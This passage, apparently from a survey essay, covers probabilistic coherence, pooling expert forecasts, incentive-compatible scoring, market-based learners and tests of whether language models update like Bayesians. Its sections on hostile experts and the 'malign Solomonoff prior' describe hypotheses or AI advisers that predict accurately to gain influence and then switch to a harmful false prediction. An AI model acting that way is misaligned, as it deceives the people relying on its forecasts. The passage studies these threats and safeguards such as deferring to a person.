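Dragonevskiy credits most of the mathematics to earlier work. Schervish and colleagues (2002) and De Bona and Finger (2015) connected betting losses with distance from coherence, and Sherali and Adams (1990) and Wainwright and Jordan (2008) studied local versions of the coherence constraints. Dragonevskiy adds the match between the levels of local consistency and bettors of limited size.

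Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal are candidates for one job, and a model gives each a 0.4 chance of getting it. Checking these probabilities two at a time finds no inconsistency, since Ann and Ben could each have a 0.4 chance with 0.2 left over for neither. But all three add up to 1.2, and at most one candidate can get the job. A bettor who sells one share in each candidate at these prices receives 1.2 and pays out at most 1, a profit of at least 0.2. If the bettor can sell only one share in total, selling a third of a share in each guarantees a profit of at least 0.067, which is also the distance from 0.4 to 1/3, the nearest coherent price.

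Correcting the prices also makes them more accurate. Lowering each to 1/3 reduces the total squared loss from 0.68 to 0.667 if one of the three gets the job, and from 0.48 to 0.333 if none does. Dragonevskiy extends a result by Predd and colleagues (2009) to prove that moving to the nearest prices that satisfy a given level of consistency reduces squared loss in every possible world. The "nearest" prices are those with the smallest sum of squared changes.

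A model that passes the checks at one level can still make large errors at higher levels. If it gave each of ten candidates a probability of 0.5, every pair would be coherent, but the total would be 5. A bettor who could combine all ten would be guaranteed a profit of 0.4 per share. The number of groups to check grows quickly with k, even though the time is polynomial for each fixed k. A thousand claims contain about 500,000 pairs, 166 million groups of three and 2.6 × 10²³ groups of ten.

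The polynomial-time result also assumes that the checker is given the combinations of truth values that are possible within each group. These are obvious for the candidates, but in mathematics it can be hard to tell whether even a single claim about a digit of pi can be true. A practical check would have to treat any combination its rules don't exclude as possible, much as a logical inductor does with plausible worlds. Unlike the logical induction criterion, such a check can reject a single day's prices.

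Dragonevskiy concludes that any reasoner with limited computing power can be coherent only up to some level. This seems too strong, because a reasoner can be built to be coherent. If it stores a thousand complete worlds and answers each question with the fraction of them in which the claim is true, its answers are perfectly coherent and often take little computation. Finding worlds that satisfy a given set of constraints, or that match probabilities someone has already assigned, is the hard part. Calling the levels degrees of understanding also overstates what they measure, since a model that gives every claim and its denial a probability of 0.5 passes all the checks on denials with no information about which claims are true. Dragonevskiy accepts that coherence is necessary for knowledge but not sufficient.

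### Pseudodistributions

Barak and Steurer (2014), whose work Dragonevskiy cites as a forerunner, describe a more powerful set of limited checks in *Sum-of-squares proofs and the quest toward optimal algorithms*. Their checks apply to averages of expressions built from the truth values, such as A + B or A × B. In a pseudodistribution, the average of the constant 1 is 1, the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, and the square of a simple enough expression never has a negative average. Real probabilities pass all these checks, but some pseudodistributions do not correspond to any real probabilities.

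These tests can catch errors that checks on pairs miss. If A, B and C are the truth values of the claims that Ann, Ben and Cal get the job, at most one of them is 1, so (1 − A − B − C)² always equals 1 − A − B − C. At prices of 0.4 each, the average of this square would be 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, which is impossible because a square is never negative. The same test rejects prices of 0.5 for each of ten candidates, which would give an average of −4. It uses only the individual prices and the fact that no two candidates can both get the job, so it avoids searching through larger groups.

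The allowed complexity of the expressions, called the level, plays a role similar to k. *Efficient Algorithms for Outlier-Robust Regression* (2018) states that if n bounded variables and m constraints have a real solution, an algorithm can find a pseudodistribution that approximately satisfies the constraints at level ℓ in time (n + m)^O(ℓ), which is polynomial for a fixed level.

*A Nearly Tight Sum-of-Squares Lower Bound for the Planted Clique Problem* (2016) interprets pseudodistributions as the beliefs of an observer with limited computing power. Suppose someone hides a clique, a set of points that are all connected to each other, in a large random network. The network may fully determine which points belong to the clique, but an observer who can't find it may still reasonably give each point a probability of belonging. This is logical uncertainty, like being unsure of a digit of pi you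 haven't calculated. The observer's beliefs can pass every test at their level even when there is nothing to find. For example, some random logic puzzles have too many constraints to be solvable, yet a limited algorithm can still produce consistent-looking estimates of what the solution is like.

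## What hostile or strategic experts can do

Forecasts can be consistent with one another and still mislead if some of the experts behind them are dishonest. The regret bound for log loss holds for any outcomes and any expert forecasts, so it holds even when an expert lies. But it limits only how far the forecaster's total loss can exceed the best expert's. It doesn't prevent serious harm in a single round or give experts a reason to report what they believe.

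### One costly error after a good record

Suppose one expert has 99% of the weight in a Bayesian mixture and gives an event a probability of 0.01, while all the others give it 1. The forecast is

0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.0199.

If the event happens, the forecaster's log loss is 3.9 and the expert's weight falls to 0.0099/0.0199, or just under half. This large correction comes too late for decisions already based on the forecast. For example, if the event was a dam failure and the town below had planned to evacuate at any forecast above 5%, the town would not have evacuated.

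The error barely changes the average score, since a loss of 3.9 adds only 0.004 per round over 1,000 rounds. The expert also recovers easily. Starting from a thousandth of the weight, it had to outscore the rest of the pool by a total of 11.5 in log loss to reach 99%. After the error, it has to outscore them by only 4.6 to return to 99%.

Counting important rounds more heavily does not solve the problem. If the loss in one round can be c times as large as usual, Hedge's regret bound grows by the same factor, so it still allows an error of that size. Capping the weights helps more. If no expert could have more than half the weight, the forecast in the example would be 0.505. But a cap gives good advice too little weight when the leading expert is honest, and two copies of the same program can together hold more weight than the cap allows one expert.

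### Experts who want more weight

Some experts misreport because they want influence. The website FiveThirtyEight, for example, combined polls into election forecasts and published ratings of the pollsters. A poor rating could cost a pollster business. Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, study experts who choose their reports to maximize their expected weight after the next outcome.

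A standard algorithm multiplies each expert's weight by 1 − η × loss. Suppose the loss is the absolute difference between the report and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. An expert that believes yes has a 49% chance expects to lose 0.4998 by reporting 0.49 and 0.49 by reporting 0, so it reports 0. If a second expert with equal weight is certain of yes, their average belief is 0.745, but the algorithm receives one 0 and one 1 and has to break a tie.

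Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that honest reporting is always an expert's best strategy exactly when the multiplier is a proper scoring rule, meaning a score whose expected value is highest when the expert reports their true probability. The multiplier 1 − η × loss is proper with squared loss but not with absolute loss. Proper rules also stop groups from gaining by lying together, because a group's expected total weight is the sum of its members' expected weights.

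When the forecaster is scored by absolute loss and the experts are honest, a standard deterministic algorithm loses at most about twice as much as the best expert in the long run. If experts misreport to gain weight, it can lose four times as much as the best expert would have lost by reporting its true beliefs. Roughgarden and Schrijvers looked for rules that give experts no incentive to misreport. The best one they found lowers the ratio to 3.41, and they prove that no such rule of this type can reach two.

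Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, argue that experts care about their share of the total weight, since doubling everyone's weight would change nobody's influence. Squared loss then no longer guarantees honest reports. In a version of their example, 100 experts start with equal weight and η is 0.5. One expert believes that yes has a 50% chance, and the other 99 report 0. After a yes, the others lose half their weight, so a given weight gives the first expert about twice as large a share of the total as it would after a no. This expert therefore gains more from a low loss after a yes, and it maximizes its expected share by reporting about 0.66. The lie raises that share by only about 1.5%.

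Freeman and colleagues remove the temptation with the update

new wᵢ = wᵢ(1 − η(lossᵢ − average loss)),

where the average uses the current weights. The new weights already add up to 1, so they need no rescaling, and an expert's share falls in a straight line as its own loss rises. A proper loss then makes honesty optimal. The regret bound is 2√(T ln N), the same as Hedge's. In tests on data from a FiveThirtyEight forecasting contest, the rule had almost the same regret as standard algorithms. For squared loss, however, Hedge has a better guarantee, in which regret does not grow with the number of rounds.

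This rule assumes that experts think only one round ahead. *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) gives the first rule that makes honesty optimal for experts who plan further ahead and also makes average regret shrink to zero. Before each round, the algorithm runs a new lottery for every past round. Each lottery picks one expert at random and gives it a penalty point with probability 1/2 + loss/4. The algorithm then follows the expert with the fewest points. An expert cannot gain by sacrificing one round for a later one, because each lottery depends on only one round's forecasts.

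The drawback is a regret bound that grows roughly with √(TN) instead of √(T ln N), making it about 12 times as large for a thousand experts. Komiyama and colleagues suspect that every honest rule must have a bound of about this size. Their proof also assumes that experts regard the rounds as independent.

The Bayesian update multiplies an expert's weight by the probability it gave to the outcome, which is not a proper scoring rule. An expert who believes that yes has an 80% chance expects a multiplier of 0.68 if it reports 0.8, and 0.8 if it reports 1. Like betting everything on a favourable gamble, exaggerating raises the expert's expected weight but carries a 20% chance of losing all of it permanently. An expert who instead wants to maximize the expected logarithm of its weight will report its beliefs honestly, for the same reason that a Kelly bettor who believes yes has an 80% chance puts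 80% of their money on yes.

Like the bettors that Beygelzimer and colleagues analysed, these experts must also ignore their own effect on the pooled forecast. Suppose A and B each have half the weight, A believes 0.8 and B reports 0.4. If A accounts for its own influence, it maximizes the expected logarithm of its share by reporting 0.69. *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* (2024) points out that Hedge also fails to reward honesty, even when experts care only about their weight before rescaling. Of the rules the paper studies, all those that do reward honesty amount to betting schemes in which experts stake weight and the winners collect exactly what the losers give up.

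All these results assume that experts care only about their weight. A drug company advising on the safety of its own product may be willing to lose future influence to make one forecast that favours the product.

### Hypotheses with aims of their own

Solomonoff's mixture may contain experts of this kind even though nobody put them there. In 2016, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that some programs in the mixture simulate worlds with intelligent inhabitants, who might try to steer the forecast. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) sets out the argument in detail.

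The mixture penalizes long programs but not slow ones, so a short program can simulate a simple universe for long enough that intelligent life evolves there. The program might output the state of one location at regular intervals. Inhabitants who understood their physics could work out that universes like theirs contribute to Solomonoff mixtures elsewhere. They could take control of the locations most likely to serve as output and use them to send accurate predictions about our world, which would increase the program's weight in our mixture. When we relied on the mixture for an important decision, they could send a false prediction that served their own ends.

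This matters only if such a program has about as much weight as an honest one that simulates our universe. The honest program also has to specify which part of the universe produces the data, and Xu expects this to take many bits. The other program can leave that out, because its inhabitants can work out who is likely to use the mixture for something important. Xu guesses that they would ignore all but one in a million to one in a billion universes, and all but one in a thousand decisions. They could then give each remaining decision 10⁹ to 10¹² times as much weight, which is equivalent to shortening the program by 30 to 40 bits.

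Their own universe could take very few bits to specify. Xu estimates that about 16 bytes would be enough for Conway's Game of Life (a grid of cells that follows a few simple rules), a suitable starting pattern and a way of reading the output. Identifying one particular important decision might take a million bytes. Xu presents both numbers as rough guesses.

A program that predicts honestly and then switches need not be longer than one that never switches, because its code contains only the simulated physics and the switch is a choice the inhabitants make.

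The bound on the mixture's total loss is a better defence. If a 1,000-bit program predicts every observation with certainty, the mixture's total log loss cannot exceed 693 nats, so the mixture can give the truth a probability of 0.02 or less at most 177 times. A hostile program that keeps making false predictions soon loses its weight, so it poses little danger if we can recover from mistakes. But as with the dam, a single false prediction may cause harm that we cannot recover from.

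It is also unclear how the inhabitants would find the output. From inside their universe, they cannot see which locations the program reads, or whether a given change will produce a 1 or a 0. Xu replies that they could work out which ways of reading their universe are simplest and try many at once. A guess with a one in a thousand chance of being right reduces their weight only as much as 10 extra bits of program length would, so this objection succeeds only if the output is much harder to find than that. Civilizations with different aims might also cancel out each other's influence. However, weight falls exponentially with program length, so the civilizations with the shortest programs could have most of the influence.

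In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) came to take the argument more seriously for a different reason. Solomonoff's mixture does not include the assumption that it runs on a computer inside the world it predicts. Under its starting weights, the observations could as easily come from the inside of a star as from a robot's camera. A universe whose inhabitants simulate important decision-makers would explain why the data come from the camera, which would save some of the bits needed to describe their source. Wyeth still guesses that the mixture is not malign in practice. The hostile universe would have to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and have a great deal of computing power, and its inhabitants would have to care about influencing other universes.

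Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, argues that the worry does not depend on Solomonoff's mixture. An AI system that advises on a high-stakes decision might reason that many simulated copies of it exist, and conclude that it is probably in a simulation whose creators want to influence its answer. It could reach this conclusion by ordinary reasoning, however it weighted its hypotheses.

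The story about other universes is very speculative, and a reasoner with limited computing time could not run such programs anyway. A more practical problem is that we cannot tell from a good record whether an expert predicts well because it describes the world correctly or because it is trying to gain influence. The risk is small in a pool of one-line rules but might matter in a pool that contains large learned models.

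Rich traders pose the same problem. In the earlier example, a trader with 99% of the money in a Kelly market could push the price to 0.02, at a cost of about half of all the money in the market. Logical induction eventually includes every polynomial-time trader, and its time limits do not rule out traders that plan, because the limits grow every day. Other traders can bet against a distorted price without a complete theory, but this helps only if they have enough money to move the price back before someone acts on it. The logical induction criterion gives no protection here, because it allows prices to be wrong on any finite number of days.

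### Acting only where the leading hypotheses agree

If nobody can tell which hypotheses are hostile, a program can be cautious by acting only when all the leading ones agree and asking a person otherwise. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda developed this idea in 2021 for programs that learn to imitate a person. Each hypothesis assigns a probability to every action the person might take.

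In a simple version, the program keeps every hypothesis whose weight is at least some threshold α. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses gives it. With the remaining probability, it lets the person decide and then updates the weights. Suppose one hypothesis gives "wait" a probability of 0.9 and "sell" 0.1, and another gives them 0.7 and 0.3. The program waits with probability 0.7, sells with probability 0.1 and lets the person decide with probability 0.2.

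As long as the true hypothesis stays above the threshold, the program never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. The person may also choose the action when asked, so in this example the action's total probability is at most 1.2 times what it would be if the person always decided. A hostile hypothesis might predict the person's choices perfectly for years and then give a disastrous action a high probability. If the true hypothesis gives that action zero probability, the program will not take it on its own, however much weight the hostile hypothesis has. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also proved that the program asks for help less and less often.

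The true hypothesis can lose weight through bad luck, but large losses are unlikely. Under the true probabilities, the expected value of 1 divided by its weight never rises, so the chance that its weight ever falls below α is at most α divided by its starting weight. If it starts at 0.001, for example, the chance that it ever falls below 0.00001 is at most 1%.

So α has to be well below the true hypothesis's starting weight, which nobody knows. Setting α very low is safe but can lead to many requests for help, because up to 1/α hypotheses can be above the threshold and any of them can trigger a request. If the true hypothesis is 100 bits long, α has to be below 2^(−100), and the program may keep asking for help for a very long time. If none of the hypotheses is true, the guarantee fails. The method also needs a person who can answer in time and whose own choices are safe.

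### Forecasts that change what they predict

Even honest experts can do harm when people act on their forecasts. Suppose a forecaster publishes the chance that each of a series of similar banks will fail. If the forecast is below 0.5, depositors leave their money in and the bank has a 10% chance of failing. If it is 0.5 or higher, they withdraw their money and the chance is 90%. Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 are then both accurate, because each leads depositors to act in the way that makes it true.

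If one expert always says 0.1 and another always says 0.9, the starting weights may determine whether depositors panic. With 60% of the weight on the first expert, the forecast is 0.42, depositors stay calm and the first expert usually gains weight. With 40%, the forecast is 0.58, depositors panic and the second expert usually gains weight. The regret bound holds in both cases because it compares losses only on the outcomes that occurred. After a panic, the first expert scores poorly, even though its forecast would have been right if depositors had believed it.

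The two forecasts score equally well, each with an average log loss of 0.325. If a panic instead made failure 99% likely, a forecast of 0.99 would have an average loss of 0.056. A forecaster that could predict the effect of its forecasts and aimed only to improve its score would then prefer the forecast that causes the panic. One remedy is to score the forecaster only on forecasts that nobody sees before the outcome. This removes the incentive, but the forecaster then learns to predict what happens when nobody sees the forecast, which may not be what people want to know.

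Publishing a forecast can also make it wrong. If a forecast of 50% or higher led regulators to rescue the bank, lowering its chance of failure from 90% to 10%, no published forecast would be accurate. If the regulators' response increased gradually with the forecast, some forecast would be accurate, for the same reason that a market with continuous traders can price claims about its own prices.

### Who moves last

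*Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (Svozil, 2026) describes an extreme case of self-defeating forecasts, a market designed to beat one particular trader. The trader is a deterministic program that sees past prices and outputs an exact number of shares to hold. The program that sets prices contains a copy of the trader's code and runs it before each price move. It then lowers the price by a fixed percentage if the trader is about to hold shares and raises it if the trader is betting on a fall.

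Suppose the trader holds one share in the first period, bets against one share in the second and holds nothing in the third. With a starting price of 100 and moves of 10%, the prices are 100, 90, 99 and 108.9. The trader loses 10 in the first period and 9 in the second. Svozil's theorem states that for every trader of this kind there is a price path on which every bet loses money and only staying out of the market avoids a loss.

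Conversely, if a known program generates prices that change in every period, a trader can run that program and profit every time. The two results are compatible because each side wins only when the other's program is already fixed. If each program had to simulate the other before choosing its move, neither would ever finish. If both sides choose at random and in secret, they are playing matching pennies, and neither can expect to gain.

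An adversary who picks each outcome after seeing the forecast can impose a log loss of at least 0.693 in every round by always choosing the outcome that the forecaster considered less likely. The regret bound still holds, so over T rounds every expert i in the pool must lose at least 0.693T − ln(1/wᵢ). The adversary therefore can't impose this loss on the forecaster every round without imposing almost as much total loss on every expert. An expert that ran a copy of the forecaster and predicted the opposite would do very well, but it could not be in the pool, because the forecaster has to run every expert in the pool before making a forecast.

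In logical induction, the market sets prices only after it has the polynomial-time traders' formulas. But a slower program with time to run the whole algorithm could compute the prices before choosing its orders, and profit by trading on sentences about those prices, such as "my price today is below 0.5".

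## From forecasts to actions

A forecaster finds out whether it rained, whatever the forecast was. A doctor who chooses between two treatments finds out only how the chosen one worked. Choosing is therefore harder than forecasting, because options that nobody takes produce no evidence.

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between A and B, each of which pays a reward between 0 and 1. A market prices the reward from each option, and the agent takes the one with the higher price. A pays 0.5 and B would pay 0.7, but B's price is 0.4, so the agent always chooses A and the market has to refund every bet on B. A trader who knows B's true value earns nothing by buying at 0.4 unless the price rises above 0.5 and the agent chooses B. A rich trader who wants the agent to avoid B can keep offering to sell at 0.4 without risking any money. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded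 Inductive Rationality*, note that choosing actions by a logical inductor's prices also fails because it is difficult to judge options the agent does not take.

### Bayesian agents and bandit algorithms

A Bayesian agent chooses the option with the highest expected reward under its mixture. Suppose it is sure that option A yields 0.5, and it gives a weight of 0.6 to the hypothesis that option B yields 0.3 and 0.4 to the hypothesis that B yields 0.7. B's expected reward is 0.46, so the agent chooses A. Both hypotheses predict A's reward equally well, so the weights never change. Even if B actually yields 0.7, the agent never discovers that B is better.

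An agent that plans ahead would try B once. The trial lowers that round's expected reward by 0.04 and has a 40% chance of adding 0.2 to every later round. However, if the agent also assigns a 20% probability to the hypothesis that trying B even once ends all future rewards, it will avoid B however many rounds remain, so it will never collect the evidence that this hypothesis is false.

A bandit algorithm receives only the reward of the option it picks, so it keeps testing every option by choosing partly at random. The standard example is EXP3, which Peter Auer and colleagues analysed in 2002. Like Hedge, it keeps a weight on each option. It usually picks an option with probability proportional to its weight, but occasionally picks one uniformly at random. It then divides the reward by the probability it had of picking that option, records the result, and records zero for every other option.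 For example, if it had a 10% chance of picking an option that pays 0.6, it records 6 when it picks that option and 0 when it does not. These records average 0.6, which is the option's actual reward.

With K options and T rounds, EXP3's expected regret is at most

2.63√(TK ln K).

For ten options and 10,000 rounds, this bound is 1,262, or 0.126 per round. Hedge is given the reward of every option after each round, and its bound is 303. A version called EXP4 combines the recommendations of N experts, and its bound has ln N in place of ln K. Both bounds require that rewards not depend on random choices the algorithm has yet to make.

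### Hypotheses that bid for control

Oesterheld and colleagues use an auction instead of random choices. They call any program that outputs a recommended option and a promised reward a "hypothesis", so it need not describe how the world works.

In each round the agent faces a decision problem, which is a finite set of options. It chooses one, estimates the reward, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory does not define what the other options would have paid. The agent also considers only the current round's reward, not how its choice affects later rounds. It is a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, if it meets two conditions:

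- **No overestimation.** The average of (estimate − reward) over all rounds so far must not stay above zero by any fixed amount in the long run.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have evidence against it. The evidence comes from test rounds, in which the agent takes the option that the hypothesis recommends. The hypothesis's record is the sum of (reward − promise) over its test rounds. In the rounds where it promises more than the agent's estimate, this record must fall towards minus infinity.

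Each condition is easy to meet on its own. An agent that always estimates 0 never overestimates, and one that always estimates 1 covers every hypothesis because none can promise more. To meet both, the agent has to set its estimates as high as any promise it cannot discredit, and then earn that much on average.

Suppose that in each round one option pays a different remote binary digit of pi and the other pays a known amount x, which also varies. A hypothesis that recommends the known amount and promises x always earns x, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least x. If the digits look random to the agent, a hypothesis that recommends the digit and promises 0.49 will earn about 0.5 per test. Its record cannot keep falling, so the estimate must also reach 0.49. The same applies to any other promise below 0.5. The agent must therefore earn an average of at least the larger of x and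 0.5, which it can do only by nearly always taking the digit when x is below 0.5 and the known amount when x is above 0.5.

The promises are necessary because the agent does not choose its tests at random. If it compared hypotheses by their average reward, it might test a good one only on problems where the rewards are low for every option, and a bad one on problems where they are all high. A promise can change with the problem, which makes the comparison fairer.

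### How the auction works

To build a BRIA, Oesterheld and colleagues give each hypothesis some wealth. A hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and collects the reward. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, such as 1/(n × i²) for hypothesis i in round n.

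Suppose a hypothesis with a wealth of 2 promises 0.9 for an option that pays 0.5, while a rival promises 0.6 for an option that pays 0.6. Without the allowance, the exaggerating hypothesis wins four rounds, and its wealth falls to 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and finally 0.5. The rival then wins every round, paying 0.6 and getting it back. With the allowance, the exaggerating hypothesis gets another test only when its wealth has risen above 0.6, and that test returns its wealth to 0.5.

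Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, every hypothesis can eventually accumulate enough money for another test. But the sum grows slowly, and all the allowances over a million rounds add up to less than 24. The agent's total overestimation over those rounds cannot exceed that amount, because hypotheses can only lose money they have received.

The auction also prevents cheap bets against B. A hypothesis can keep the agent away from B only by promising more for another option, and it loses money if that option pays less than promised.

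The construction works for any sequence of decision problems and rewards. Suppose a program can list all the hypotheses, and each takes time at most proportional to g(t) in round t. The agent then needs only g(t) times a factor that can grow as slowly as we like, because it can add hypotheses to the auction gradually. It does need some extra time. If the agent ran within the hypotheses' time limit, one hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never test this hypothesis and would therefore fail the coverage condition.

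The criterion guarantees nothing about any particular round, and learning can be extremely slow. With the allowance above, the hundredth hypothesis would need about 10²¹⁷¹ rounds to accumulate 0.5. An allowance of 1/(i²√n) also meets the requirements and reduces this to about six million rounds. The limit on total overestimation over those rounds would be about 8,000, or 0.0013 per round.

### When the payoff depends on a prediction

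A choice can affect its own payoff if someone predicts it. In the simplified adversarial offer, the safe option pays 0.5. The risky option pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe option on this problem, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew everything that followed from its own code would know its choice in advance. If it knew it would choose the safe option, the risky option would be worth 1 and would be better. If it knew it would choose the risky option, that option would be worth 0 and the safe one would be better. So no deterministic agent can both know its choice here and choose the option with the higher value.

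A BRIA handles this case easily. A hypothesis that recommends the safe option and promises a reward of 0.5 is always right, so the agent must eventually average at least 0.5 per round. The risky option gives no reward whenever the agent takes it, so the agent takes the safe option in nearly every round.

Ordinary regret gives a different verdict. Suppose a deterministic agent plays safe in a fraction f of the rounds, and so earns 0.5f per round. Always playing safe would have earned 0.5. The usual calculation leaves the risky option's payoffs as they were, so always taking the risk appears to earn f. The average regret is therefore

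max(0.5, f) − 0.5f.

An agent that always plays safe earns 0.5 and has a regret of 0.5, which comes entirely from a payoff of 1 that the agent could never have collected. Playing safe only half the time gives the lowest regret, 0.25, but it also halves the agent's earnings to 0.25.

Randomizing can bring regret down to zero if the predictor cannot foresee the random choice, but low regret may still be the wrong aim. Oesterheld and colleagues show this with a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which a predictor has already acted on a forecast of someone's choice. If the agent takes option 1 with probability p, option 1 pays 0.25 + p/2 and option 2 pays p/4 more. An agent that always takes option 1 earns 0.75 with a regret of 0.25, while one that always takes option 2 has no regret but earns only 0.25, the lowest expected reward possible in this problem.

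Some philosophers would still choose option 2, because it never pays less than option 1 once the prediction is fixed. That argument is weaker for an agent that faces the problem repeatedly and can see what each policy earns. When nobody predicts the agent's choices, this objection to regret does not apply, and EXP3 has the advantage of a bound for a stated number of rounds.

When two BRIAs play a game, the payoffs also depend on what each agent is like. The agents can learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. However, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that play can settle arbitrarily close to any outcome that gives both players more than they could guarantee by themselves, so the criterion permits cooperation but does not require it.

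### Paying for earlier steps

A BRIA ignores later rounds, but many tasks need a long series of actions before any reward arrives. John Holland's classifier systems, from the 1970s and 1980s, used a market to reward the early steps. Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber describe these systems in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*. Each classifier is a simple rule that can post a message when its condition matches the messages already on a shared list. Matching classifiers bid for the right to post, and the winners pay the classifiers that were active one step earlier, a scheme Holland called the bucket brigade. If the last rule in a chain has an expected reward of 1, it might bid 0.9 for its turn. The rule before it receives the 0.9, so it can bid almost that much for its own turn.

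Holland's system could create money, and several rules could share a reward without a clear owner. A rule could therefore profit by being active when the reward arrived, even if it had made the result worse. Baum's *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* proposed a stricter market called Hayek, after the economist Friedrich Hayek. The winner of each auction owns the whole world for one step. It pays the previous owner, acts, and collects any reward along with the next winner's bid. Trades between agents neither create nor destroy money, so a new agent can profit in the long run only by increasing what the whole group earns.

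*Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) describes an economy of agents that started as random programs. Rich agents created mutated copies of themselves, and agents that lost their starting capital disappeared. The task was to copy a stack of coloured blocks by moving one block at a time. The economy learned to solve almost all random problems with stacks of 200 blocks, while competing methods solved stacks of eight at most. When Baum and Durdanovic picked auction winners at random, with probability proportional to their bids, the economy never solved stacks of more than six blocks. When they let agents create money, the agents learned to do that instead of solving the problems.

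Kwee and colleagues had much less success with their version of a later Hayek system. It usually stalled at stacks of about five blocks, and they called keeping it stable "an art". Even when they installed five rules that already solved the task, allowing new agents to enter slowed progress sharply. The system did solve a small maze that required one bit of memory. Because their version differed from the original in several ways, their findings do not refute the 200-block result, but they suggest that sound property rights are not enough to make such a market learn reliably.

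### Neural networks and language models as traders

Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020) write in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* that nobody had proved that these earlier bidding schemes optimized the whole group's reward. Their own scheme is an auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. If every agent bids the total reward it expects from acting now, assuming the best possible actions afterwards, the group acts optimally and no agent can gain by changing only its own bid. This makes the optimal policy an equilibrium, but it does not show that agents who start with poor bids will learn to reach it.

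In the usual design, which *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) calls a deep market, one agent at a time buys the whole state of the world and passes it on. The paper proposes a wide market, which divides the state into goods so that many agents can work at once and each has to value only the goods it uses. The design assumes a way to find prices at which supply equals demand for every good, but computing these prices is often intractable.

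Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also prove that a deep market can reproduce the calculations of a standard neural network. The construction makes each layer an agent and gives wealth only to agents with the right parameters. It therefore shows that a market can represent a trained network, but it does not show that trading would find the parameters. They report no experiments, and they list convergence and optimality among the theoretical results the field most needs.

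Experiments with language models have since produced mixed results. In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) ran auctions among agents that shared one model but had different prompts. New agents replaced bankrupt ones, and successful agents produced variants of themselves. On a set of mathematics problems, the market averaged 43.9% across runs and reached 57.0% in its best run, while a single unrestricted agent scored 51.9%. On financial research, the market averaged 52.5% and a single agent scored 45.0%. Removing the auctions lowered the market's average to 48.0%, while removing the new agents that corrected failed ones lowered it to 26.0%. Replacing bad agents therefore seems to have mattered more than the auctions.

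Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, trained a small neural network to set each agent's bids and left the language models unchanged. On a task that required gathering information from several publishers, the market succeeded 73.4% of the time. The same model working alone succeeded 48.4% of the time at about a third of the market's cost, and a stronger model succeeded 78.8% of the time at ten times the market's cost. With a different method of learning to bid, the market's success rate was only 40.0%. On another question-answering task, the market and the single model performed almost equally, at 85.0% and 84.8%.

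Gemp and colleagues also found that their markets need competition at every step. In a simulated chain of translations with one agent per step, a lone buyer could bid almost nothing. The agents before it could not cover their costs, and the chain collapsed. Adding competitors restored it. Chang and colleagues had assumed that every agent has an exact copy, but exact copies compete away all the profit, so agents would have no reason to take part.

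The theory does not yet show that these markets will keep working as they grow. Qi and colleagues prove that surviving bids approach the value of the best available agent, but only if payoffs are stable and nearly optimal newcomers keep arriving. They also show that a group of colluding agents can survive as long as it does not lose money to outsiders. Gemp and colleagues leave collusion and malicious bidding for future work, and their main language-model tests rely on a central model to score each agent's relevance. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026) reports that Qi's team had tested only 10 to 17 agents at a time and still planned to compare the market with stronger single models given the same computing budget.

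## Testing language models for beliefs that can be bet against

Researchers can test a language model's answers against both the Bayesian and the market standard, even though the model has no list of weighted hypotheses or table of prices. To apply the Bayesian standard, they track how its probabilities change as it reasons or reads evidence. To apply the market standard, they treat its probabilities for related claims as prices and calculate how much a bettor could be sure of winning.

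### The martingale test

This test checks the rule, from the bookmaker argument, that a Bayesian's probability today must equal its expected value tomorrow. Suppose a Bayesian with a uniform prior over a coin's bias has seen 7 heads in 10 tosses. Their probability of heads on the next toss is 8/12, or 0.667. It will rise to 9/13 (0.692) after a head and fall to 8/13 (0.615) after a tail. The expected value is 0.667 × 0.692 + 0.333 × 0.615, which is again 0.667. Mathematicians call a series with this property a martingale.

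*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) applied the test to in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt. Several researchers had suggested that this approximates Bayesian inference. Falck and colleagues gave a model some observations, let it continue the series, and fed the continuation back to it as data. Invented observations contain no new information, so on average they should not change the model's predictions. If they do, a drug company that has results for 50 patients and asks the model to fill in 50 more could get different estimates for patients 51 and 100, although the patients are interchangeable.

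The models ranged from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4. After 50 coin tosses, most models passed when they generated 25 more, but GPT-4 was the main exception. Failures were more common when they generated 100. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on short written records of symptoms and diseases.

Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. Their conclusion holds for exact Bayesian inference, but small faults accumulate over a long series. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps. They kept most of their series short for this reason. They used artificial data, and the models they tested are now old.

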